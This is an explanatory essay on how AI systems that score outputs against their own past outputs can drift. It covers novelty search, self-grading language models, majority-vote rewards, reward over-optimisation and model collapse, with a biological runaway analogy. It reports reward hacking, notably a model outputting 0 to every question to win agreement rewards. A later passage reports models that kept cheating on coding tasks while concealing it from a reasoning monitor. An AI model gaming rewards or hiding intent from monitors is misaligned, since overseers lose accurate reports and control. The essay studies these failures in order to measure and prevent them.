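# Drift in AI systems that compute their evaluation criteria from their own past outputs

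## The parts of a system that sets its own standard

Most machine learning systems improve by producing something, receiving a score for it, and changing to raise the score. People usually set the scoring rule in advance. A chess program gains a point for a win, a photo-sorting program gains one for matching the label a person attached, and neither program can change what counts as a win or a match. But in some systems, the rule for scoring new outputs depends partly on the system's own earlier outputs. A system may score each new robot controller by how much its behavior differs from that of earlier controllers. A language model may grade its own answers and then train on the grades. The standard in such a system changes as the system runs, and it can move away from what the builders wanted.

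Researchers build these loops because fixed objectives can mislead a search and because human judgement is expensive. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lie close to the goal. Rewarding robots for getting near the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while rewarding them for finishing somewhere new solved it in 39. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) suspect that human labels also limit performance, since a model that learns only from human preferences may never do better than the people who gave them.

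*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a failure that shows how the parts of such a loop interact. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on science questions without an answer key. It answered each question several times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. By training step 846, the model had learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. On a problem about how much sucrose a solution needs, it worked out the right amount, 68.4 grams, and then wrote 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed on 0, so the reward was 1.

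The *generator* produces outputs. Here it is the language model. The *evaluator*, or judge, scores those outputs. Here it is a few lines of code that count votes. The *criterion* is the rule in force at a given moment. If most of the model's early attempts at the sucrose problem came to 68.4 grams, the criterion at that point amounted to "answer 68.4". By step 846 it amounted to "answer 0", though nobody had changed the code. An *anchor* is anything that shapes the criterion and that the loop's outputs cannot change. This system had anchors, such as the list of questions and the program that extracts the final answer from the text, but they contained no information about which answers were right.

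### The loop in notation

Write $G_t$ for the generator at step $t$, $H_t$ for the history of outputs so far, and $A$ for the anchor. The generator produces new outputs and adds them to $H_t$. The evaluator then works out the criterion

$$C_t = F(H_t, A),$$

scores the outputs by it, and a training step turns $G_t$ into $G_{t+1}$, which produces the next outputs. With an ordinary fixed reward, $H_t$ drops out and $C = F(A)$, so the same output earns the same score on the first day and the last. When $H_t$ stays in, the criterion is *self-computed*.

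The function $F$, which may be a formula, a piece of code or a standing instruction, usually stays fixed while the history that goes into it changes. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a two-legged robot that is scored on doing something new. At first, falling over in an unfamiliar way scores well. Once the record holds a few ways of falling, the robot has to stay up for a while to score at all, and eventually it has to walk. The vote-counting code above had the same structure and ended in a row of zeros, so a change in $C_t$ is not in itself a fault. *Drift* means movement away from the ranking that people would give on reflection, and *runaway* means drift that causes further drift.

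$H_t$ need not be a stored list. Novelty search keeps an archive, but a majority vote uses only the latest batch of answers and then discards them. When a model grades itself, its past answers persist as changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the model is trained on those answers before it grades the next round. Yuan and colleagues describe the usual practice with human feedback as training a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer), freezing it, and sometimes collecting new labels from people. If those labels concern the system's latest outputs, the case is mixed, because the criterion then depends on the history but people still supply the verdicts.

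### Methods of search, training and scoring

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, such as neural networks that steer a robot. It makes altered copies of them, scores each copy with a rule called the fitness function, and uses the high scorers as parents of the next generation. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trains walking robots with a variant called evolution strategies, which improves one network at a time. It tests 512 copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, then shifts the network in the direction of the changes that scored well. Both versions get information about the task only through the score, so researchers can easily swap one criterion for another. In the maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley gave both searches the same algorithm and settings and changed only the reward.

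Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, the rule a system uses to choose what to do. For a language model, the policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer. The model answers a question many times, each answer receives a reward, and training compares that reward with the average for the question. Suppose 8 of 32 answers are correct and a checker gives a reward of 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. The average reward is 0.25, so correct answers are 0.75 above average and wrong ones are 0.25 below, and the update makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If the reward instead goes to answers that match the majority, and 20 of the 32 share the same mistake, the average is 0.625. The mistaken answers are then 0.375 above average and the correct ones are 0.625 below, so the update makes the mistake more likely and correct answers to that question less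 likely.

The reward can also come from people indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, which trains a language model to follow requests, fits a reward model to human preferences, and then optimises the language model against the reward model's ratings. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", which training can over-optimise.

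Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to the same prompt, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and train the model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

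Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer (omitting the prompt for brevity), and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The quantity falls when the winner becomes likelier than it was under the reference and the loser less likely, and the training signal is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In the original method, people choose the winners, but the formula doesn't require this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that in iterative DPO, the current model writes the candidate answers. If the model also picks the winners, it is trained on its own judgments of its own answers.

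A language model can do the picking because it can follow grading instructions. It receives a question, an answer and a description of what makes an answer good, and it writes a verdict. The instructions that Yuan and colleagues used list relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and call for a score out of 5. Scores for the same answer vary between attempts, so Yuan and colleagues averaged three. Such judges are quick and flexible, but *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they can favour models similar to themselves and sometimes invent criteria. A model that judges its own answers is the extreme case of this similarity, and another survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), warns that biases may accumulate when one model both generates and judges the answers. Even with a separate judge, the generator learns to satisfy one model's approximation of human values,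 including its blind spots, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a model has moved from its starting point:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the new model, divides the probability the new model gives each answer by the probability the old model gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the old model produces heads half the time and the new one produces heads nine times in ten, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. If the models are identical, it is zero. Training often subtracts a multiple of this number from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward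 model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and without the penalty the generator can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

KL divergence can also serve as a warning sign. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on its own majority votes with only a very light penalty, and the divergence rose sharply as accuracy on unseen problems began to collapse. But the divergence measures how far the model has moved and not in which direction, so it would also rise in a model that had really learned new mathematics. The starting model is also an anchor only while it stays frozen; if each round resets the reference to the latest model, the loop produces its own reference.

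### Five families of loop

Novelty search, the method behind the maze result, scores a behaviour by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population. Quality-diversity algorithms also select for variety, but they compare the quality of solutions of the same type as well. In MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used, the collection is a grid whose cells represent types of solution, such as the different directions in which a six-legged robot might walk. A new solution enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it outperforms the occupant (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020, *Quality-Diversity Optimization*). POET generates obstacle courses while it trains walkers to cross them. It admits a new course only if an existing walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial.

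The remaining two families train language models. Self-grading models judge their own outputs, usually in rounds. Majority-vote reward treats the most common answer as correct. Shafayat and colleagues take the vote over 32 answers to each question, and *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 64.

| Family | Past output that feeds the criterion | How quickly the criterion changes | What stays fixed |
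|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Archived behaviours and the current population | As new behaviours join the population or the archive | The measurements that describe a behaviour, and the distance formula |
| Quality-diversity (MAP-Elites) | The best solution so far in each cell | Whenever a solution fills a cell or displaces the occupant | The fitness function, the descriptors and the grid |
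| POET | Current walkers' scores on a proposed course, plus the record of earlier courses | As the walkers train, though it applies only when POET proposes new courses | The reward formula, the obstacle types, the 50–300 band and the simulated physics |
| Self-grading language models | The model's own graded answers, by way of its weights | Once per round of training | The human-written seed examples and the grading instructions |
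| Majority-vote reward | The current batch of answers to the same question | At every training step | The questions, the program that extracts answers and the voting rule |

The families differ widely in how much of the standard the history controls. In MAP-Elites, a solution's fitness is the same whenever the program measures it, and the history only sets the fitness that a new solution must beat. POET also scores its walkers by a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues reward forward movement, subtract small amounts for tilting and effort, and subtract 100 points for a fall, on every course and at every stage of the run. The run's history determines which courses exist but doesn't change how walkers are scored on them.

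Majority vote has no equivalent of that fall. Its fixed parts would treat a batch of identical wrong answers the same as a batch of identical right ones, and Shafayat and colleagues point out that an optimal policy under this reward is to give the same response to every question. The criterion also changes at every step, whereas when a model grades itself in rounds, people can test the judge between rounds.

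Yet majority vote can work very well for a time. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent without an answer key. The reward depends on a link between agreement and correctness that the model already has when training starts, and nothing in the training loop maintains that link. Researchers have since tried many variants, including rewards for a model's confidence. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when such rewards can replace checking against correct answers.

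## Drift, runaway and legitimate change in a standard

All five kinds of loop change their criterion as they run, and novelty search would not work if it didn't. To tell harmful change from useful change, one can hold some outputs fixed and watch how the criterion scores them. Choose a set of outputs, ask people to rank them after careful thought, and call that ranking $V$. At each step $t$, score the same outputs with $C_t$, without adding them to the history, and compute

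$$A_t = \frac{\text{pairs that } C_t \text{ and } V \text{ put in the same order}}{\text{pairs that } V \text{ puts in order}}.$$

The denominator leaves out pairs that people consider equally good. Four answers with no ties make six pairs. If the criterion agrees with people on five of them at the start, $A_0$ is 0.83. If it agrees on three twenty rounds later, $A_{20}$ is 0.5, the average for coin flips. A lasting fall like this is drift. If the majority vote on the sucrose problem favoured 68.4 grams at first and 0 by the end, agreement on that pair of answers went from 1 to 0.

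Identifying runaway requires measuring agreement, tracking the loop's own score (the average reward that $C_t$ gives to the generator's new outputs), and having people judge some of those outputs.

| Case | Agreement $A_t$ | The loop's own score | What drives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Steady, if $V$ takes the history into account | Can go either way | The rule works as its builders meant |
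| Improvement of the judge | Rises | May fall, because a better judge catches more mistakes | Better information or skill in the evaluator |
| Neutral wandering | Steady while only tied outputs trade places; beyond that, it moves by chance | No lasting trend | Chance, which the loop neither amplifies nor corrects |
| Runaway | Falls | Keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls | Winning outputs shift the criterion, which then favours more of the same |

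Neutral wandering becomes drift once it affects differences that people care about, but it doesn't reinforce itself. The measure also depends on which outputs are in the set. A judge may still rank last month's answers correctly but misjudge a style of answer that the generator has just started to produce, so the set needs fresh examples. Anyone who adds them should re-score the whole set with saved copies of the earlier judges so that the values of $A_t$ remain comparable.

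### Three hard cases

In novelty search, a way of falling over that once scored well scores almost nothing after a hundred similar falls. People who choose novelty search want behaviours that the search hasn't tried, so they should rank outputs by how much each would be worth adding to the current archive. By that ranking, the old fall deserves its low score, though the change would look like drift if $V$ ranked behaviours by quality alone. The search would be drifting if it started to reward differences people consider trivial, such as a fall that ends two centimetres further left.

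A judge that grows lenient is harder to classify. If it adds one point to every score, the ranking and $A_t$ stay the same. The extra point does no harm when training only compares answers, as DPO does. It matters when a pass mark decides which answers enter training, or when scores are capped. On a five-point scale, for example, answers that used to earn 4 and 5 now both earn 5. The definition can handle this if people place the pass mark in the ranking as an item. Leniency then lowers $A_t$, because the judge ranks some answers above the mark that people rank below it. The judge–truth gap, which compares the share of answers a judge accepts with the share that are correct, measures leniency more directly.

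Human judges' standards also shift, and can become stricter or more lenient. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), users voted on pairs of answers from chatbots with fixed weights. "Both are bad" votes rose for 17 of 18 models, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month across the models, so a platform that tracked each one separately would have concluded that 17 had got worse. Subtracting the monthly change on pairs that didn't involve the model in question cut the average trend to 0.19 points, which suggests that most of the rise came from users becoming stricter. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found a shift towards leniency. Raters scored AI-generated ideas in two waves, and the second batch earned 0.29 points more than the first, but a human-written idea that appeared unchanged in both waves gained 0.44 points. Correcting for each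 rater's change on that idea removed the apparent improvement, leaving a difference between the batches of −0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

Both studies detected the change in the judges by using an item that stayed the same. Testing a judge only once, before the loop started, would have missed this change. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how evaluators' preferences change in agent systems, makes the related point that even a well-calibrated evaluator can become coupled to an agent that keeps adapting to its feedback.

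The last hard case is a change in $V$ itself, since people may revise their ranking after they see the results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine practitioners as they wrote tests for a language model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

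Such revisions could mean that people have worked out what they want, or that they have lowered their demands to fit what the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar revisions and left open how far they were genuine changes of standard and how far they were reactions to the particular outputs people saw. Keeping dated versions of the ranking helps a little. If $C_t$ agrees less with the old $V_0$ but more with the revised $V_1$, the criterion has changed in the same direction as people's ranking. To test whether the revision was justified, one could ask reviewers who never saw the loop's outputs whether they would make the same one.

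No formula settles which version of $V$ should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He values the first exposure at −100, but it changes him, and he values each later one at +100. Over more than two steps, the best policy for maximising Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment is always to show him conspiracy theories. Scoring every step by his initial preferences avoids this, unless he starts out as a believer, in which case the system keeps him one. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that in many settings only inaction is optimal. Freezing $V_0$ for ever is therefore not a neutral choice, and anyone reporting drift should state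 which version of $V$ they used.

### Over-optimisation and model collapse

Two well-known failures resemble drift but can happen while $A_t$ stays fixed. One is over-optimisation, in which a generator trains too hard against an imperfect, unchanging reward. To measure it cheaply, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

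One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning the bracket becomes $\alpha - \beta \log d$.

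The proxy always ranks a given set of outputs the same way, so it cannot drift. Instead, the generator moved towards answers that the proxy had always scored wrongly. Gao and colleagues also show that random error would slow the rise of the gold score without reversing it if the error were independent of true quality and either bell-shaped or bounded, so some other kind of error must have caused the fall.

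*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe work by Wolf and others in which retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round of retraining helped less than the last.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related the achievable gain to the number of human comparisons $M$ and the divergence $K$ that training may spend. The gain grows roughly as

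$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

so the safe divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data. Their experiments ran from 600 comparisons to 300,000. That 500-fold increase raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent. The exact shape is less certain than the slowness, since in their main test $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0. A loop that keeps training on a fixed stock of human comparisons raises $K$ and leaves $M$ where it is.

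Model collapse can happen without a judge, when each generation of a model learns from data the previous generation produced. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare bird. A sample of 500 sentences will miss the bird about 61 per cent of the time, and a model that learns only from that sample may never mention it again. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then trained successors on its output. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The first model scored 34 on real text, and successors trained without any of the original data scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation kept a random tenth of the original data, scores worsened only slightly.

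Researchers have since disputed how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating old data alongside new only delays collapse, and that every round may need fresh real data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, answered the question for a simple case, in which each round estimates the mean and covariance of a bell-shaped distribution from all the data so far. In this case, any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, prevents collapse. If batches have constant size, the share can shrink towards zero, provided that the sum of (real share)/$t$ over rounds $t$ grows without limit. A share that falls like $1/\log t$ meets this condition, but one that falls like $1/t^{0.1}$ does not. Convergence can be very slow once generated data make up more than half of each batch, so this long-run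 guarantee may offer little protection over a few rounds.

When a system scores its own outputs, collapse (a loss of variety in the generator) can occur together with drift (a loss of agreement in the criterion). The model that answered 0 to everything lost both its variety and its standard, because its answers were also the votes that set the standard.

### Fisher's runaway and Lande's model

Runaway requires the outputs selected by a criterion to change that criterion. The biologist Ronald Fisher proposed a process of this kind in the early twentieth century to explain ornaments like the peacock's tail, which seem to make survival harder.

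Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, describe the mechanism for species in which males contribute only genes. Females who prefer long tails tend to mate with long-tailed males, so their young tend to inherit genes for both the long tail and the preference. When long-tailed males father more young, the preference spreads with the tail. Nothing selects for or against the preference directly, because a female raises the same number of young whichever male she picks. Fisher suggested that a preference might start as useful, by favouring healthier males, and then become strong enough to override natural selection.

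Russell Lande put this into equations in 1981, which Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues restate in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection* (2009). In each generation, the average ornament changes by $\tfrac12 G\beta$ and the average preference by $\tfrac12 B\beta$. $\beta$ is the combined selection on the ornament from survival and mate choice. $G$ is the heritable variation in the ornament, and $B$ is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, which measures how far they are inherited together. Both changes are halved because each trait appears in only one sex. Evolution stops wherever $\beta = 0$. This happens along a line of combinations of ornament and preference, because for almost any ornament, some strength of preference exactly balances the harm to survival.

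### A worked illustration

The following version is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Imagine a language model that grades its own answers. Let $z$ be the average length of its answers, measured from the length that a fixed penalty favours. Let $y$ be the judge's taste for length, meaning how much longer than the current average it likes an answer to be. The net pull on length is

$$b = a\,y - s\,z,$$

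where $a$ is the influence of the judge's taste and $s$ is the strength of the penalty. Each round of training changes length by $Gb$ and taste by $Bb$. Taste changes because generator and judge share their weights, so training on longer answers also shifts what the judge likes. The pull therefore changes by $a(Bb) - s(Gb)$, which gives

$$b_{t+1} = (1 + aB - sG)\,b_t.$$

Every point with $b = 0$ is an equilibrium, because neither length nor taste changes there. These points form the line $y = (s/a)z$. The pull shrinks from round to round if $aB$ is slightly smaller than $sG$, and grows if $aB$ is larger than $sG$.

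With $G = 1$, $s = 0.1$ and $a = 0.2$, the line is $y = z/2$. Suppose both scales start at zero and an accident raises the judge's taste to 1, which creates a pull of 0.2. With $B = 0.25$, the pull shrinks by 5 per cent a round, and by the time it has died away, length has risen to 4 and taste to 2. An accident that raised taste to 2 would have left them at 8 and 4, and one that lowered it to −1 would have left them at −4 and −2. The process is stable in every case, but where it settles depends on the accident, and nothing brings it back to zero.

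With $B = 0.75$, the pull grows by 5 per cent a round, or about 11-fold in 50 rounds. By then, length is close to 42 and taste is above 32, and both are rising faster each round. Because the judge rewards length more and more, the model's own grades also rise.

Even in a stable loop, an accident moves the standard further when the loop is close to the threshold. With $B = 0.45$ the pull still dies away, but the same accident moves length by 20 instead of 4. If small accidents keep happening, the standard wanders along the line, and does so further the closer $aB$ comes to $sG$. (Biologists call such random change "drift", whether or not anything of value is lost.) In Lande's model, the spread among separate populations grows in proportion to time, and faster near the threshold. Uyeda and colleagues simulated pairs of populations that began at the same point and found that random change along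 a stable line could leave them largely unwilling to interbreed, even in populations of a thousand or more. By analogy, identical copies of a self-grading loop could end up with different standards even if none of them ran away.

Now add a force that returns the judge's taste to a fixed value $y^*$, for instance by retraining it each round on the same human-labelled examples. Taste then changes by

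$$Bb - k(y - y^*),$$

where $k$ is the strength of the force. Length stays still only if $b = 0$, and taste then stays still only if $y = y^*$, so the line shrinks to a single equilibrium at $y = y^*$ and $z = (a/s)y^*$. For small steps this point is stable if $k$ exceeds $aB - sG$. In the runaway example that means $k > 0.05$, and with full-sized rounds the threshold is slightly higher, at about 0.056. With $k = 0.1$, length and taste overshoot and swing back, and the swings get about 2 per cent smaller each round. The force only helps if $y^*$ is a good standard. A judge tied firmly to a bad one will return to it just as dependably.

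Biologists reach a similar result when they give preferences a fitness penalty. According to *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, such penalties typically replace the line of equilibria with a point, though runaway can still occur under many conditions. In the simulations of *Evolution of female multiple mating*, where both preference and display carried penalties, the preference settled at the level where mutation balanced selection. When the penalties were small, the display temporarily moved away from its own mutation-selection balance, then returned as the preference weakened.

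The form of the preference also affects how easily runaway starts. In the illustration, the judge favours answers longer than the current average. If it favoured a particular length instead, its pull would weaken as answers approached that length, and runaway would be harder to start. In Lande and Arnold's condition, runaway requires $B/G$ to exceed a quantity $\alpha$ when females prefer more than the current average, but $\alpha + 1$ when they have a fixed favourite. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* put simulated genetic values into Lande's condition, which predicted no runaway in any run with fixed favourites. Uyeda and colleagues likewise consider the stable case more likely in many natural systems.

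### Where the analogy with trained models breaks

Mate choice creates the link between trait and preference in animals, and shared weights may create it in a self-grading model, but nothing guarantees that $B$ is positive or stays the same from one round to the next. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* argues that runaway doesn't require inheritance, since it can also arise when animals adjust their preferences to their social surroundings. If the judge is a separate frozen model, $B$ is zero and the judge's preferences cannot change, so the remaining danger is ordinary over-optimisation.

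The equations are also linear, whereas real scores have limits. A majority-vote reward cannot exceed 1, so runaway ends in a state like the row of zeros, where every attempt agrees and the reward cannot rise further. The model also leaves out behaviors that can occur when two populations compete, such as cycling through the same strategies. A language model has many traits besides length, and a penalty on one does not restrain the others.

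A trained model may also respond to the way people monitor it, whereas natural selection doesn't plan. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which Baker and others used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and catch cheating on programming tasks. Once the monitor's verdicts became part of the reward, models could learn to keep cheating without revealing their intentions in the reasoning. No single number $B$ captures this kind of response. For simpler traits such as length, an experiment could estimate $B$ by training for one round on answers selected for that trait, re-scoring a fixed set of answers, and measuring how far the judge's preference has shifted.

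## Novelty search and its archive of past behaviour

Novelty search has the simplest evaluator of the five families, a distance formula that does not measure how good a behaviour is. It still did much better than the goal-directed search in the maze experiment, but when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's walls, novelty search almost always failed too.

### The argument from deception

An objective usually rewards candidates for coming closer to the goal. Lehman and Stanley argue that this goes wrong when the intermediate results a search needs, which they call *stepping stones*, don't look like progress. They call such an objective *deceptive*. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder as the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers together, and a score for pulling them apart would penalise that move. Stepping stones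 are harder to identify in advance when the goal is more ambitious.

Some of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images by choosing the ones they like. Users collectively bred a picture of a skull in 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley (2013) recall in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* that when they made that skull the target for the same algorithm, 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

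Nobody can list the stepping stones, so novelty search rewards any behaviour sufficiently different from those it has already found, in the hope that the stepping stones will be among them. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) argue that the task limits how many different behaviours are possible, in reply to the objection that there may be no end of them. A robot in a maze has to finish somewhere inside it, and a great many different neural networks finish at the same spot, so the search only has to cover the possible end points.

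*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) questions whether deception is a reason to give up objectives. Its method splits the objective into parts, such as the progress a robot makes in each region of a maze, and chooses parents by comparing candidates on these parts in random order. On a deceptive maze, this method found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, without explicitly rewarding variety. The comparison didn't include novelty search, and the result doesn't weaken the case against using a single distance-to-goal score.

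### How the search scores a behaviour

The designer first chooses a *behaviour characterisation*, the list of measurements by which two behaviours count as similar or different. In the main maze experiments it was the robot's position when time ran out, and the route didn't matter. The program then repeats five steps:

1. Run a new controller and record its behaviour.
2. Find the $k$ nearest behaviours in the archive and the current population, and average their distances from the new one.
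3. If that average exceeds a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
4. Use high scorers as parents of new controllers.
5. Check separately whether the controller has reached the goal, and stop if it has.

The score in the second step is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k}{k},$$

where $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the distances from behaviour $x$ to those $k$ neighbours. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15, kept a population of 250 and started the threshold at 6. The threshold can depend on the history as well. In the version that Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) describe in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, it rises when too many behaviours enter the archive and falls when too few do.

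For example, suppose that a behaviour is a single number, that $k = 2$, and that the program compares new behaviours only with the archive. If the archive holds 0, 1 and 2, a behaviour at 5 is 3 away from its nearest neighbour and 4 away from the next, so it scores 3.5. If the archive later holds 0, 1, 2, 4.5 and 6, the same behaviour is 0.5 and 1 away from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.75. With a threshold of 2, it would have entered the archive the first time but not the second.

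### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. A neural network used their readings to steer and drive the robot. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation, so it tends to try simple controllers before complicated ones. Each run tested up to 250,000 controllers, and a robot succeeded if it finished within five units of the goal.

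The fitness-based search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. As a control, a third search gave every robot a random score.

| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for fitness-based search. On the hard maze, scoring by closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring at random.

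Woolley and Stanley repeated the hard-maze experiment with similar results. Fitness-based search solved the maze in 4 of 30 runs, and novelty search took 33,320 evaluations on average. Rewarding robots for passing a series of waypoints along the correct route took 26,954 evaluations. An objective can therefore work well if its designer already knows the intermediate steps. Novelty search came fairly close to that performance without any information about the route.

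Novelty search also outperformed fitness-based search outside mazes. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, describing each gait by the robot's position at one-second intervals. Over 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from fitness-based search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from fitness-based search.

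### Removing two walls

When two outer walls were removed from the hard maze, robots could drive out into a large empty area, and novelty search did not do significantly better than fitness-based search. Lehman and Stanley explain that a robot outside the maze can finish somewhere new just by heading in a slightly different direction, so the search can keep finding new end points without learning anything about getting round walls.

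The number line shows the same effect. Suppose the archive holds every whole number from 0 to 6 and a wall stands at 6. No behaviour the robot can reach scores more than 0.5. Without the wall, a behaviour at 8 scores 2.5 and one at 20 scores 14.5, so the scores favour moving further outwards.

The walls of the closed maze anchored the search, although they were not part of the scoring rule. Robots soon reached the end positions that were easy to get to, and the remaining ones took some navigation to reach. Ranking robots by novelty therefore came close to ranking them by what they added to the search for a route. The behaviour characterisation also helped, because it recorded the robot's position and the goal was a position. If Lehman and Stanley had recorded the number of turns instead, the robot could have produced new behaviours by spinning on the spot.

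The goal check detected success by comparing each robot's final position with the goal. It had no effect on which robots became parents, so it couldn't steer the search. In the open maze it worked exactly as well as before, but there were fewer successes to detect.

It is harder to say whether the open maze produced drift in the strict sense. People who wanted a maze navigator would rank a robot that turned a new corner inside the maze above one that stopped a little further out in the empty area, and the novelty score could easily reverse that ranking. Lehman and Stanley counted successes and didn't measure how well the novelty score agreed with such a ranking. Agreement may have fallen as more robots escaped, or it may have been poor from the first escape.

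### A test with 400 dimensions

Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search with a much wider behaviour characterisation. They recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run, which describes a behaviour by 400 numbers instead of two. The search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance. If a narrow characterisation had helped to anchor the search, the wider one should have made it perform worse.

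Their explanation is that NEAT tries simple networks first, and aimless, erratic paths usually need complicated ones. The walls may also explain it, since these runs took place in the closed maze. The distance formula adds up squared differences over all 200 positions. A robot that enters a new part of the maze halfway through its run differs greatly from its predecessors at about 100 of them, whereas a wobble on a familiar route changes each position only slightly. Robots that reached new places could therefore still get the high scores.

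The number of dimensions seems to matter less than which differences in behaviour are easy to produce and how much they add to the novelty score. The result doesn't show that a 400-dimensional measure would be harmless in the open maze, where large differences are easy to produce.

Making the measure coarser also did surprisingly little harm. Lehman and Stanley laid grids over the closed maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Only 4 of 960 runs failed to find a solution within 500,000 evaluations. Runs with the worst grid, which had 16 squares, took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with the original measure.

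Performance fell much further when they described each behaviour only by its fitness, which was based on distance from the goal. That version solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance from the goal now counted as identical, even if one was stuck in a dead end and the other was at the start of the correct passage. If the search found the dead end first, the robot in the correct passage got a low novelty score.

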